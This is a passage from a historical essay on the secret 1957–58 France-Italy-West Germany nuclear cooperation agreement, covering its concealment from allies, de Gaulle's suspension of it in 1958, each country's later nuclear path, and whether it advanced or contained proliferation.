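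The Belgian delegate, Champenois, said that his government had received the news with great interest but also "some perplexity". It had instructed him to ask for the text of the agreement. He said he now understood that there was no formal text, but he would still like to see any memoranda. The minutes record no correction from the French, German or Italian ambassador, although their governments had signed a formal text in November.

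Rumbold advised the delegates against issuing a communiqué, because press interest had died down and a statement might revive it. The council agreed that if anyone asked, the WEU's secretary-general would say only that the three countries had informed the council of their cooperation and that it was taking place within the WEU. Britain had worried about Franco-German arms work for a year and had just failed to get a clear answer about it. But it still helped keep the matter out of the papers, presumably because a public row over German nuclear weapons would have embarrassed the whole alliance.

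### How much did the three governments hide?

Most of what Zoppi read out was true. The steering committee existed, the partners intended to inform the others about weapons they had chosen, and they had at least admitted that military nuclear research was possible.

The claim that they had taken no decision was misleading. The November protocol covered research into military uses of nuclear energy, and Taviani had told the Americans that each country was to have warheads within five years. The best defence of the statement is that the ministers had suspended the nuclear part three weeks before the council met, so no decision was in force that day. The ambassadors may also have known little beyond their instructions. But anyone in the room who knew about the protocol had less excuse for letting the Belgian delegate believe that no formal text existed.

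The partners hid less from the United States. By the end of February, American officials had heard about warheads, a target date and a division of labour in which France would develop nuclear weapons. But they had heard this in pieces from people who contradicted one another, and none of them is on record as telling the Americans that the defence ministers had signed a protocol in November.

The partners had reason to treat their allies differently. The Americans could give them missiles, uranium and technical help, or seriously obstruct them, so it made sense to tell Washington enough to bargain. The Dutch and the Belgians had little to offer and might object. Britain had useful knowledge and was close to Washington, but it was also the ally most likely to oppose any German part in nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much the Americans told London of what Taviani and Strauss had disclosed.

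### The Soviet Union

Several governments expected a Soviet reaction to the project. The Foreign Office listed this among its worries in February 1957, and that November Strauss and Brentano wanted secrecy partly to avoid such a reaction. Moretti, citing Isenbergh's despatch to Dulles of 28 February 1958, argues that Moscow would have acted if the United States had given the project large-scale help, but he describes no Soviet protest against F-I-G itself. The press had reported the January meeting in Bonn, so the Soviet government could have known that the three countries were working together on arms. It is unclear whether it knew about the nuclear part.

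Soviet leaders often objected to West German nuclear ambitions in general. According to Engelsberg Ideas, they used Adenauer's remarks about nuclear weapons to justify their pressure on the West during the Berlin crisis of 1958–61. That crisis began in November 1958, five months after de Gaulle's government had suspended the nuclear part of the F-I-G agreement. The Soviet complaints are poor evidence of what Moscow knew about the agreement, because Adenauer's public statements and the American weapons in West Germany were reason enough for them.

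## Why did the nuclear work stop in 1958, and what did each country do next?

French domestic politics did more damage than American discouragement or awkward questions at the WEU, neither of which had stopped the three partners by May 1958. Gaillard's government lost a vote in parliament on 15 April, a week after Chaban-Delmas had signed the protocol on the enrichment plant, and stayed on only as a caretaker. On 13 May settlers and soldiers in Algiers rebelled, fearing that Paris would negotiate with the Algerian nationalists. Pflimlin took office that night, with a new defence minister.

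A telegram that Grazzi sent to Rome on 21 May records the French promise to apply the November protocol in full. The promise held only until Pflimlin resigned on 28 May. On 1 June parliament made de Gaulle prime minister, largely because it feared a military coup, and he also took the defence portfolio.

### The council of 17 June

On 17 June de Gaulle chaired a restricted council, a meeting of only the ministers and officials concerned with a subject. The council suspended the nuclear part of the agreement because de Gaulle believed a country should never share atomic weapons with others, according to Moretti's chapter for Bini and Londero, which draws on a 1990 article by the historian Colette Barbier.

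Soutou calls the refusal de Gaulle's first foreign-policy decision on returning to power. De Gaulle had been in office for little more than two weeks and faced a rebellion in Algeria, so he is unlikely to have studied the plant's cost at length. He seems to have acted on a conviction he already held. While out of power, he had helped to defeat the European Defence Community and to change parts of the Euratom treaty, both of which threatened France's freedom to make bombs. He also ordered an end to the nuclear cooperation with Israel once he understood how far it had gone.

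### Loose ends over the summer

The CEA was still pursuing talks at the end of July, six weeks after the council, when it invited German defence officials to discuss the enrichment plant. Perhaps it was ignoring Prime Minister de Gaulle, or perhaps he had refused to share weapons but was still willing to take German money for the uranium.

The Israeli case makes disobedience quite believable. Soutou finds that for a long time, even after 1961, French officials, scientists and industrialists largely failed to carry out de Gaulle's orders to stop helping Israel, and that they probably did not tell him everything they were doing. The CEA had its own reasons to delay ending its cooperation with the Germans, since it needed an enrichment plant and someone to pay for it. But the other explanation is also possible, because a ban on sharing weapons did not prevent Germans from helping to finance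 a French plant, if they were content with very little in return.

De Gaulle's remarks confuse matters further. According to Taviani's memoirs, he assured Quaroni that he favoured a "European atomic bomb". Strauss makes an even odder claim in his memoirs, that de Gaulle told the ambassador he had been the mind behind the project all along. Moretti, who cites both memoirs, takes the second remark as cunning. "European" may also have meant something different to de Gaulle than it did to Quaroni. De Gaulle wanted a European defence independent of Washington, and a French bomb that protected France's neighbours would have served that purpose without giving them any say over it.

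Amintore Fanfani, who became Italian prime minister at the beginning of July, met de Gaulle on 7 August. According to the account that reached the British Foreign Office, de Gaulle stressed joint military research and even mentioned a European bomb, and Fanfani and Adenauer later agreed to treat the idea with extreme caution. Fanfani had told Adenauer, whose private secretary told a British diplomat, so the account may have changed in the retelling. Fanfani's diary confirms only that he and de Gaulle talked about the atom. Moretti finds no particular military meaning in the entry and suspects that de Gaulle, if he did mention a bomb, may have been toying with Fanfani.

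Some time after August, Italy withdrew from the deal its officials had made in June to pay about 10 billion lire a year. Moretti calls the withdrawal temporary, but Italy never helped pay for the plant. He gives two possible reasons, unease about de Gaulle and a lack of money.

Money is the more plausible reason. In May 1960 the Italian Ministry of Defense recorded that the army wanted to back out of a promise to spend up to 500 or 600 million lire on testing tanks. That was roughly a twentieth of the yearly payment for the uranium. The civilian nuclear committee had a separate budget, but a state that had to save on tank trials was unlikely to keep up the uranium payments for years before receiving anything.

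Moretti, following Nuti, allows that Fanfani's government might count as an accomplice in ending the nuclear part. That seems a little strong. France had suspended the cooperation more than two months before Italy pulled out, so Italy's withdrawal at most made the suspension permanent.

The last trace Moretti found of the scientific research commission is an Italian military paper of 10 December 1958. He thinks the three countries probably agreed that month to end it, and he sees no reason to believe France imposed the decision. The Italian Ministry of Defense still listed the commission in 1960 as part of the committee's structure, but only four of the six commissions had been working regularly, and this was not one of them.

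In the middle of that December, Fanfani complained to Adenauer that the three defence ministers could have avoided the whole mess of atomic weapons production if they had followed political directives all along.

### How much of it was de Gaulle's doing?

According to Barbier, de Gaulle stopped the project because it might have led to sharing atomic weapons, which he did not believe in. Moretti thinks this gives de Gaulle too much credit, and that he at most ended a nuclear project that was already in serious trouble and perhaps beyond saving.

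Part of his case concerns American technology. In January 1958, Ambassador Bruce reported from Bonn that the American lead was a "big problem" for the French because it made the Germans less willing to adopt common European weapons. Late that year, the West Germans chose an American fighter, the F-104 Starfighter, after the Americans hinted that it would eventually be able to deliver nuclear weapons. Strauss thought it would have been "illogical" to hang a French bomb under an American plane.

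Moretti adds that Washington could not support the project because doing so would have upset relations with Moscow. Italy also had little money. The project had weak political support, which Taviani later called its greatest weakness. The three defence ministers had arranged it largely among themselves, and Strauss was the only signatory still in his post when the CEA sent its invitation. Chaban-Delmas had left the defence ministry in May and Taviani at the beginning of July. Taviani's successor, Antonio Segni, strongly supported the three-country agreement, but he had not negotiated it and his prime minister had doubts about it.

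These are good reasons to think that the three countries would never have had a working joint deterrent, but they explain the French decision in June less well. The West Germans settled on the Starfighter after de Gaulle's council had met, and the French decision may have made their choice easier. An enrichment plant needed money and a great deal of electricity, not American aircraft, and de Gaulle's governments found enough of both to build one without partners. Moretti does not report that the West Germans, who had most of the money, had refused to pay.

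The ministers had already suspended the nuclear part of the agreement in January, then signed a new protocol reviving it eleven weeks later. The June suspension could also have been reversed under the old system, in which French governments often lasted only a few months, but de Gaulle stayed in power until 1969. His refusal best explains when the work stopped and why it never resumed in Paris. Moretti's points mainly explain why West Germany and Italy resisted so little, since by 1959 both had American weapons to turn to.

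De Gaulle's refusal does not seem to have come mainly from distrust of the Germans. People have often suspected him of wanting to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and Soutou thinks the American government did too. Soutou finds this suspicion unconvincing, because de Gaulle frequently remarked that West Germany could build a bomb whenever it decided to. De Gaulle also ordered an end to French help for Israel, which suggests that he was following a more general rule.

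### Why a Gaullist had signed

Chaban-Delmas had been a follower of de Gaulle since the war, so it is strange that he signed an agreement de Gaulle cancelled almost immediately. Moretti raises this as a reason to doubt the simple version of the story but does not resolve the puzzle.

The simplest explanation for why Chaban-Delmas, a Gaullist, supported the agreement in November 1957 is probably that he was carrying out the policy of Gaillard's cabinet, which had discussed making nuclear weapons with German and Italian help days before. De Gaulle was then in retirement and had no ministers of his own. A Gaullist could also defend the terms. The plant would be in France, France was the only partner with a weapons programme, and the other partners would pay part of the cost. If they never got more than some uranium, the agreement would have strengthened the national force that de Gaulle wanted.

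This defence holds only if the warheads were to stay French. Dirk Stikker later heard from the French that Chaban-Delmas had promised to set some aside for West Germany. If that second-hand story is right, Chaban-Delmas had gone further than de Gaulle would accept. But the protocols seem to have left open who would control the warheads, so two Gaullists could easily have expected different outcomes from the same text.

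De Gaulle reportedly claimed to have been behind the project all along. If true, this would resolve the puzzle about Chaban-Delmas, but it would also mean that de Gaulle cancelled his own project within three weeks of being able to carry it out, which is harder to explain. He was more likely boasting to flatter an ambassador.

### The committee without the bomb

The Tripartite Military Committee continued, but by 1960 the Italians were disappointed with it. In the memorandum of 28 May, the Italian Ministry of Defense told Andreotti that the commissions' activity had been "very limited". The three countries had created the committee to overcome NATO's stagnation, but it had failed to do so and had produced worthwhile results only in studies and exchanges of information. Whenever the partners tried to build something, they ran into financial difficulties, especially on the Italian side.

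The 30-ton tank was the worst case. The French and the Germans had designs well under way before the committee existed, so the Italians contributed nothing to the prototypes. Buying 1,500 to 2,000 tanks, at about 170 million lire each, would have cost Italy between 250 and 350 billion lire. The Italian army decided to make do with its American M47s, although it considered them outdated. The memorandum also records a complaint that everyone was trying to impose his own equipment. The Germans had arranged with the British to compare their prototypes with the British Centurion tank, and had ignored the French prototypes.

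Cooperation on aircraft went somewhat better. French and German designs for a medium transport merged into the Transall. Italy offered technical advice but no money, because its air force found the plane too big and too expensive. The partners had fourteen competing helicopter designs, ten of them German. Germany's choice of the Starfighter ended any chance of making the French Mirage III a common fighter. The partners moved production of the Hawk anti-aircraft missile from the committee to NATO, where American contributions offered better prospects.

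In 1960 Britain proposed to join the three countries' study of a fighter that could take off vertically. France and Germany, partly out of courtesy, asked for Italy's opinion before they agreed. The committee's air commission then invited British representatives to a meeting in Rome that June.

Nuclear weapons did come up again in discussions about what an aircraft or missile should be able to carry. Moretti found the records in the Italian state archives and describes them in his chapter for Bini and Londero. When the missile specialists met in Rome in May 1960, they could not agree on a common air-to-surface missile, so they listed what each country wanted. Four of the seven types on the list were to have nuclear warheads, but the only missile all three countries could agree on was conventional.

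At the end of that year the French and German defence ministers agreed to develop a joint strike fighter. The French candidate was a vertical take-off Mirage able to carry nuclear weapons. The two countries asked Italy to take part, but Moretti found no significant follow-up. France then tried to interest its partners in the AS-30, an air-to-surface missile with a planned nuclear version. In April 1962 American experts were helping the French study how to fit a nuclear warhead to it, and two months later the French asked the Italians to help fund the work. The Italians cared more about not being left out of the Franco-German tank project. Their air force declined in January 1963 because it wanted only weapons that its own Starfighters could certainly deliver.

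Moretti treats this as a possible continuation of the agreement's nuclear part, though a slight one. The officers discussed how a missile might carry a warhead, but he does not report any talk of making warheads together or sharing control over them. He is right that historians have neglected the committee. Some of its commissions met until 1973, and Italy withdrew the year after. He infers from the committee's long life that the cooperation was sincere, which is probably true of the officers who sat on it. But its long life does not show that they achieved much, and the Italian verdict of 1960 is a reason not to judge the committee by how long it lasted.

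### France builds alone

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. The bomb used plutonium, so it did not need the enrichment plant that the three ministers had planned to finance. France wanted highly enriched uranium mainly for the next stages, thermonuclear weapons and submarine reactors, and had to wait until 1967 for the Pierrelatte plant to produce it.

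That year France was also stuck on the design of a thermonuclear bomb. According to Soutou, Sir William Cook, who had helped develop the British one, gave the CEA a brief technical hint that an approach it considered unpromising was the right one. Soutou regards the episode as established, but nobody knows why Cook did it, or whether the British government hoped to improve its chances of joining the Common Market. France tested a thermonuclear device the next year. From 1970 the Americans also helped, at first with the safety of French weapons and later by indicating which of the designs under study looked most promising. Soutou concludes that such help was useful only to a country that had already found most of the answers itself.

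De Gaulle refused to sign the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. He objected to this inequality, and he did not believe a treaty could stop a determined country. Yet his government announced that France would respect the treaty's spirit, and French and American officials had been meeting regularly since 1961 to share information about nuclear exports. In practice, at least when his officials obeyed him, de Gaulle was stricter about the spread of nuclear weapons than his predecessors of 1956–58 had been.

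### West Germany and American warheads

The West Germans built the F-104G, their version of the Starfighter, under licence. The aircraft became one of their main means of taking part in nuclear sharing, in which German crews trained to deliver American bombs that stayed in American custody. This gave West Germany a nuclear role within a few years of F-I-G, much sooner than the French plant could have.

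For a time it seemed the United States might offer more. Under Kennedy it proposed the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries. The West Germans were keen on it, but the Americans stopped pursuing it in the mid-1960s. Late in 1966 they circulated a draft non-proliferation treaty. Nuti writes in his chapter for Bini and Londero that the draft clearly showed the United States preferred a treaty to such nuclear sharing.

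West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. The treaty prohibited much of what Adenauer's promise of 1954 had still allowed. A member without nuclear weapons may not make them anywhere, receive them from anyone, or seek help in making them. West Germany therefore could not have accepted a French warhead in a crisis without breaking the treaty. In the treaty on German unity of September 1990, the two German states renounced possession and control of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture.

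Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) explains West German restraint mainly by American pressure. Gerzhoy argues that a promise of protection does not in itself stop an ally from wanting nuclear weapons, because the ally can always doubt the promise. In his account, the threat to withdraw that protection worked. American governments made it clear that West Germany could lose the troops defending it if it insisted on a nuclear option.

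Soutou instead emphasises the new policy towards the Soviet Union that the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wanted when it took office in December 1966. The coalition accepted the treaty in principle because the Soviets would not have taken such a policy seriously from a country that was keeping its nuclear options open.

Gerzhoy's explanation accounts better for the period as a whole, because West Germany depended on American troops throughout, and it fits Adenauer's anxiety not to upset the White House in 1957. But West Germany was just as dependent in the years when its governments resisted, so dependence alone does not easily explain the change at the end of the 1960s. An explanation of that change must also include the new leaders in Bonn, who thought they had something to gain in the East.

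### Italy's Jupiters and a reluctant signature

Italy also turned to American weapons. In March 1959 it agreed to take thirty Jupiter missiles, which were based in Apulia, in the south. Italian crews manned them, the Americans kept custody of the warheads, and both governments had to consent to a launch. The Americans removed the missiles in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Italy had the prestige of a nuclear role for about three years without having to finance a French plant.

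Some Italian diplomats kept hoping for the European alternative. In September 1959 Quaroni still believed that Italy might persuade France to reopen the nuclear part of the agreement, which Moretti considers an illusion. Brosio, the ambassador in Washington, became almost obsessed with a European bomb. In 1963, after moving to Paris, he opposed the Multilateral Force because he thought it would ruin the chances of building such a bomb. His government took the more practical view that Italy could take part in nuclear affairs only through the United States.

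The American draft treaty of 1966 therefore shocked the Italian government. That June, Prime Minister Aldo Moro had instructed his foreign minister that no disarmament proposal should affect the collective nuclear projects Italy supported. Italy signed the NPT in 1969 but ratified it only in 1975, after a bitter domestic dispute. Meanwhile, according to Nuti's chapter in Bini and Londero, it tried to improve its standing through work on uranium enrichment and nuclear engines for ships. In the 1970s Italy became a shareholder in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, so it eventually helped pay for an enrichment plant in France, though this one made fuel for power stations.

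### German forces in a French nuclear exercise

Nuclear cooperation between France and Germany remained sensitive for decades. In July 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said his predecessors had refused French offers to cooperate, according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences*. His own government accepted an offer because Russia had become more threatening and American protection less certain, both of which had also worried Adenauer.

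On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", a plan to extend French nuclear protection to other European countries and sometimes send French nuclear-capable aircraft to their bases. France and Germany set up a nuclear steering group that month. On 17 July, at the Nörvenich air base near Cologne, Merz announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. He presented this as an addition to NATO's nuclear sharing, under which Germany still hosts American bombs. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Bundeswehr will take part in French nuclear exercises*, he said at a press conference that day that the cooperation might eventually lead to a new doctrine but that it was too early to tell.

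France and Germany's joint fighter project, the Future Combat Air System, had just collapsed after years of quarrels. Their earlier plan to share the Mirage had failed in 1958.

The exercise that Merz promised was slow to come. The day before his announcement, French Rafales and German Eurofighters had practised aerial refuelling but did not simulate a nuclear strike. Defense News' *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (2026) passed on a report that the Germans would take part in Poker, the regular French rehearsal of a nuclear raid, in September. N1's *Jedina članica EU-a s nuklearnim oružjem simulirala nuklearni udar*, a Croatian account of that month's Poker, says about fifty aircraft flew and mentions no German ones.

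Britain did this first, on 20 and 21 October, when Royal Air Force Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike, according to Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow*. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) called it a revolution for a French force that had always worked entirely alone. In mid-November, Swedish Gripens trained with Rafales in northern Sweden. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?*, written after that exercise, still gives the July training as Germany's contribution. It lists ten countries in the French scheme, but not Italy, which had joined F-I-G largely to avoid being left out.

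Under the 2026 arrangement, Defense News reports, France retains sovereignty over its nuclear weapons and makes every decision about their use, while Germany and the other allies may take on conventional tasks. Macron has said that France continues to pay for its own nuclear programme. Germany contributes conventional forces and has no claim on the weapons, whereas in 1958 the West Germans would have helped pay for a French enrichment plant and might have had a claim on some of the bombs. De Gaulle's council could have accepted the 2026 terms.

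## Did the agreement open a path to nuclear weapons or keep its members from seeking their own?

By June 1958 West Germany and Italy had agreed to help pay for a French enrichment plant, but this had produced no plant, uranium or warheads. Whether the three-country agreement was leading them towards nuclear weapons or making them less likely to build their own depends largely on what they would have done without it.

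The containment claim is that a country inside a shared project is less likely to develop the capability alone than it would have been outside. Good evidence would be that West Germany or Italy dropped a national programme because of F-I-G, or that French officers blocked some German work. If the project was holding a partner back, one would also expect that partner to start its own programme once the project ended.

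The agreement would have opened a path to nuclear weapons if it gave its members means or permission they otherwise lacked. Evidence of this would be transfers of uranium, drawings or trained people between members, or allies dropping their objections. A member would then have needed less time to build a bomb after deciding to.

The agreement could have both opened a path to nuclear weapons and kept its members from seeking their own. West Germany, for example, could have received French uranium and then felt no need for a bomb of its own. But the two claims apply unevenly to the three countries. France was already building a bomb, so it was the only member with a national weapons programme to contain. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and Italy had hardly anyone willing to design them, so those two had the most to gain from the agreement.

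### Was there a path at all?

If the partners only wanted to frighten the United States into sharing its weapons, F-I-G was not leading to any particular outcome. Nuti is confident of this bargaining interpretation, "at least as far as Italy was concerned". He treats the project as the one exception to Italy's habit of seeking nuclear status through the United States. *The F-I-G Story Revisited* (Nuti 1998) also focuses on the interaction between the United States and the three partners.

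Those who see the agreement as a bargaining tool mainly cite the Europeans' warm response to the American missile offer of December 1957. Moretti's chapter for Bini and Londero explains that historians regard Italy as the best test because it was the only country negotiating over both the missiles and F-I-G. Taviani himself later conceded that Fanfani might have linked the two.

The January suspension fits the bargaining reading well, since it came a month after the American offer. The April protocol is harder to explain, because if the ministers' goal was to get American missiles, they had little reason to commit to an expensive plant four months after the offer. One could answer that the Americans had not yet delivered anything, and that Italy did not get its Jupiter agreement until March 1959. That is fair, but it makes the bargaining reading very hard to refute, because every further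 step towards a bomb then counts as more pressure on Washington.

The secrecy also makes it harder to see the agreement as a threat, since the Americans would have had to know about it. Taviani's talk of warheads by 1963 looks like such a threat, but there is no record of anyone telling the Americans about the signed November protocol, though doing so would have made the threat much more convincing.

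Soutou takes the nuclear plans more seriously. The title of his 1993 article in *Penser et repenser les défenses (suite)*, an issue of *Matériaux pour l'histoire de notre temps*, presents the agreements as a move towards a "strategic and nuclear community" of the three countries. In his later essay, Soutou also treats bargaining as a motive, but as the minimum aim of the more cautious French officials. His account can therefore be reconciled with Nuti's account of the Italians. Its weakness is that no known text gives the partners a right to any warheads.

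Heuser's article in the Journal of European Integration History (1995) treats the talks of 1957–58 as one episode in a longer search for a European nuclear force, a search that never settled who would decide when to fire. The idea still had supporters after de Gaulle returned to power. The WEU's parliamentary assembly voted for a European nuclear strike force in December 1959. In November 1963 the French Senate voted 169 to 64 against funding the national force, which Heuser attributes to objections to a purely national programme. So some in France favoured sharing, but they never controlled policy after June 1958.

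*Le parachute de secours*, an essay in *Politique internationale* on a possible Franco-British deterrent, cites F-I-G as evidence that France never conceived its nuclear programme as strictly national. That seems too generous to France, which adopted its plutonium plan five years before the November protocol and took the important steps to a bomb alone.

Moretti argues from the three countries' cooperation on conventional weapons. He contends that the collaboration was "too vast to simply be aimed at gaining American concessions", and that three countries would hardly have kept a military committee going into the 1970s as a bluff. He concedes that this rests on the disputable assumption that the talks about tanks and aircraft were part of the same undertaking as the plan for a European bomb. Without that assumption, the committee's long life is not evidence that the three governments were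 serious about the bomb, because governments can be sincere about building a transport aircraft and much less so about warheads.

An American document that Moretti quotes, still partly censored, describes Italy as indifferent to which of the three countries got the weapons so long as one of them did. Other American records describe Taviani as willing to help the French programme although Italy had no direct interest in nuclear arms. Italy seems to have wanted a nuclear-armed partner on the continent rather than a bomb of its own. Its position therefore does not look like a pure bluff, although it would apparently have been happy to give up such a partner in return for American compensation.

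The bargaining interpretation is therefore strongest for Italy. It is weak for France, which needed enriched uranium whatever the Americans did. West Germany is the hardest case because historians disagree about what Adenauer wanted. On balance, the agreement opened a path as far as the enrichment plant, but the ministers had not decided what would follow. New documents could change this conclusion, since the French military archives at Vincennes gave Moretti access to most of the committee files he requested but withheld those of the working group on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

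### What the partners stood to gain

German and Italian money would have gone to France, so it could have helped only France enter the field of highly enriched uranium. France managed without the money.

The uranium would have mattered more to West Germany and Italy. American intelligence estimated in June 1957 that West Germany would need up to ten years to produce a weapon, and that highly enriched uranium from abroad would halve that time. This is the best contemporary measure of how much the plant could have helped a partner.

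The Italian offer of 60 kilograms would have been enough for one crude nuclear bomb. The simplest kind fires one piece of uranium into another. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of this kind and used about 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to roughly 80 per cent, which contained some 51 kilograms of uranium-235. The Italian delivery would have contained 57 kilograms. The design was so simple that the Americans used it without testing it first, but Italy's lack of willing physicists would still have been an obstacle.

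Technical knowledge is harder to withdraw than uranium, because a government can stop shipments but cannot make another country's engineers forget how to build a diffusion plant. Soutou concludes from the help France later received that such help is useful mainly to a country that has worked out most of the answers itself. This suggests that West Germany would have learned far more than Italy, although in June 1958 there was no plant for either country to learn from.

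F-I-G also gave West Germany a legal justification, because its 1954 renunciation of nuclear weapons applied only to making them on its own territory. If the allies had accepted German payments for weapon-grade uranium, they would have found it awkward to object to the next step toward nuclear weapons. The allies never had to decide whether to object, because the partners kept the arrangement from most of them.

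Political acceptance was the closest the project came to giving West Germany a real advantage. The State Department learned in January 1958 that West Germany might have warheads by 1963, and it decided not to protest. A purely German programme would hardly have been accepted so easily. Lahti thinks West Germany had no feasible military option of its own, because other powerful states were very likely to react strongly if it pursued nuclear weapons. If so, F-I-G offered it a route to nuclear weapons that a national programme did not.

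Still, the Americans were only keeping quiet about a plan that existed mostly on paper. Public acceptance would have been harder to get. Most West Germans opposed even the storage of nuclear weapons in their country, and in September 1959 Quaroni thought that domestic politics prevented the Italian government from encouraging a revival of the nuclear part. Whatever permission the partners had depended on keeping the project secret, which would have been difficult with a large plant and three national budgets.

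### What a partnership could hold back

Some French officials hoped to watch over German rearmament from inside a joint project. France's experience with Israel suggests that this would have been difficult. In February 1961 France secured the right to control the uranium supplied for the Israeli reactor at Dimona, but Soutou finds, from the few documents available, that the controls were slow to take effect. France had built the reactor and Israel needed French help, so France had about as much influence as a supplier could hope for. It would have had less over a research centre in Karlsruhe that it had not built and did not supply.

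A joint project might also restrain its members by letting them see what the others were doing. The Tripartite Military Committee offers some indirect evidence that such visibility did not make governments give up national projects they cared about. Its members could see one another's conventional weapons but still carried on with rival tanks and helicopters.

A secret German warhead would have alarmed the French far more than a German tank did, and they might have threatened to end the cooperation or told the Americans. But being able to see what the Germans were doing would have helped only if someone was prepared to act on it.

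Sharing the cost could have had a more reliable effect, because a government that pays into a French plant every year has less money for its own and less reason to want one. Lahti describes a similar dilemma for the United States in civilian nuclear aid. Refusing to help might lead other countries to develop nuclear technology alone, with no outside control, or to turn to another power, but helping might spread the ability to make weapons. France faced much the same choice with its partners, but the risk in helping was considerably greater because it was offering material for weapons from the start.

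De Gaulle's decision in June 1958 shows how much power the founder of such a project can have. Because the plant was to be French, one meeting in Paris was enough to suspend the nuclear part of the agreement. The suspension closed this path to nuclear weapons before the partners had received anything, but it did nothing to restrain them afterwards, because France then had less influence over German nuclear work than before. A founder's power to stop such a project also shrinks with every delivery, since it cannot easily recover uranium it has already shipped.

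The Italians and some Americans were more concerned with containing France. General Mancinelli argued that F-I-G would steady French policy, and Ambassador Zellerbach preferred a three-country group to France building a force alone. Their argument made some sense while France was short of money, since two partners paying part of the bill might expect to be consulted.

But the partners' influence depended on France's need for their help, and France would have needed them much less once the project had given it a plant. The State Department officials who complained that F-I-G propped up the French national programme had recognised this, and so, in a way, had Zoppi when he doubted that anyone could restrain France through an alliance. De Gaulle confirmed it before the partners had paid anything, when he gave up their money and continued with the bomb.

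Zellerbach's preference is easier to defend than Mancinelli's prediction. A force in which West Germany and Italy had a stake might have caused less resentment in the alliance than a purely French one, even if they could not control it. In 1963 Jean Lecanuet, who led a centrist French party, complained that Gaullist nationalism was forcing France's European partners to choose American predominance. West Germany and Italy had done roughly that after 1958. But this is an argument that sharing would have been better for the alliance, not that it would have made France more cautious.

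### Four possible endings

How much F-I-G could have given its members depends on when it ended. The table compares what each would have held at four points. The two earlier rows are close to what happened, because the agreement actually ended on 17 June 1958, only ten weeks after the April protocol. The two later rows are counterfactual and assume that the partners kept paying and that their money brought the plant forward by a year or two from its actual date of 1967. Even then, the first deliveries would have come after 1963, the year by which Taviani expected warheads.

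| Project ends | France | West Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957, just after the signing | Its own reactors and plutonium programme | New civilian research centres and a signed protocol | A small military research centre and a signed protocol |
| April 1958, after the second protocol | The same, plus promises of money | An agreement to help pay for a plant, but no uranium | The same as West Germany, but with less money to offer |
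| 1963 (counterfactual) | Plutonium bombs and an unfinished plant, partly paid for by others | Engineers with some experience of enrichment, and possibly a claim on a few French bombs | Less experience, and possibly a claim on a few French bombs |
| After the first deliveries, about 1965 (counterfactual) | A working plant and uranium for thermonuclear weapons | Weapon-grade uranium and much of the know-how, but still a ban on making bombs at home | About 60 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, but few people able or willing to use it |

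The claims on French bombs in the third row are the most doubtful. They rest on Soutou's judgement of where the project was heading and on Stikker's second-hand report. France would also have had to give up some of its first bombs when it had very few.

The partners got more than this through the United States by 1963. West Germany had begun to fly Starfighters that could carry American nuclear bombs. Italy had thirty Jupiter missiles until 1963. According to Nuti, it also received about ninety nuclear-tipped Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles in 1960. In November 1958 Alessandrini, Italy's representative at NATO, boasted that Italy was for the moment "closer to the nuclear club than France is", though he admitted that Italy only hosted the warheads and did not make them.

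When the Americans withdrew the Jupiters, Italy had no missile, uranium or warhead design left, whereas a partner that had received French uranium would have kept something after F-I-G ended. The Italian defence staff understood the difference. While negotiating a nuclear agreement with the United States in 1960, it tried unsuccessfully to leave open the possibility that the Americans would one day supply nuclear weapons and materials.

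American nuclear sharing also carried some risk of proliferation. Nuti quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's view that Eisenhower's schemes could "function as a bridge" to nuclear forces under European control. They never did, because later administrations moved away from the idea.

The last step in the table is the largest, because a partner depends on France for nearly everything until the first deliveries give it material it could keep. The size of each delivery therefore matters too. Soutou notes that France's 1976 contract with Iraq provided for 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium every quarter, about enough for one bomb, subject to international inspection. He thought Iraq could clearly have diverted a shipment despite the inspections. The Italian offer of 1958 was for more than four times that amount.

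### After the project was gone

Neither West Germany nor Italy started a national nuclear weapons programme after F-I-G was suspended, which suggests that the agreement had not been holding them back. Perhaps they had little ambition to restrain, or perhaps the United States was restraining them. Lahti favours the second explanation for West Germany, arguing that American protection seemed trustworthy enough to keep the country fairly satisfied without a bomb, although West Germany kept the option of making one.

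Italy's Supreme Defence Council met on 20 February 1967 to discuss the American and Soviet draft of the non-proliferation treaty. According to Fanfani's diary, which Nuti uses, almost everyone in the government disliked the draft, and President Giuseppe Saragat seemed ready to sponsor an Italian bomb. Taviani, who had signed the F-I-G protocols nine years earlier and was by then minister of the interior, was among those who opposed him. The council decided to attack the treaty but not to pursue a national weapon.

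The end of F-I-G had not produced such a debate in 1958, when American weapons were on offer. The idea of an Italian bomb came up when the United States gave up its plans for nuclear sharing. This timing suggests that the American arrangements had done more to contain Italy than the French one had. The evidence is a single meeting recorded in one minister's diary, and Nuti warns that it is limited.

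### Does nuclear help spread nuclear weapons?

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig compared many countries and found that those which received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even after he allowed for factors such as industrial strength and dangerous rivals. He defined this assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapon-grade material, or help with plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. China built a bomb after Soviet help, Israel after French help and Pakistan after Chinese help. Japan, Brazil and Libya also received sensitive help from abroad but never built one.

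F-I-G would have met Kroenig's definition once France delivered weapon-grade uranium to its partners. Since France delivered none, the case does not belong in a list of transfers. If governments tend to cancel their most dangerous projects early, such lists omit those projects and make nuclear help look safer than it is. The lists can also make help look more dangerous than it is, because countries that seek sensitive help often already want a bomb, and some might have built one without it.

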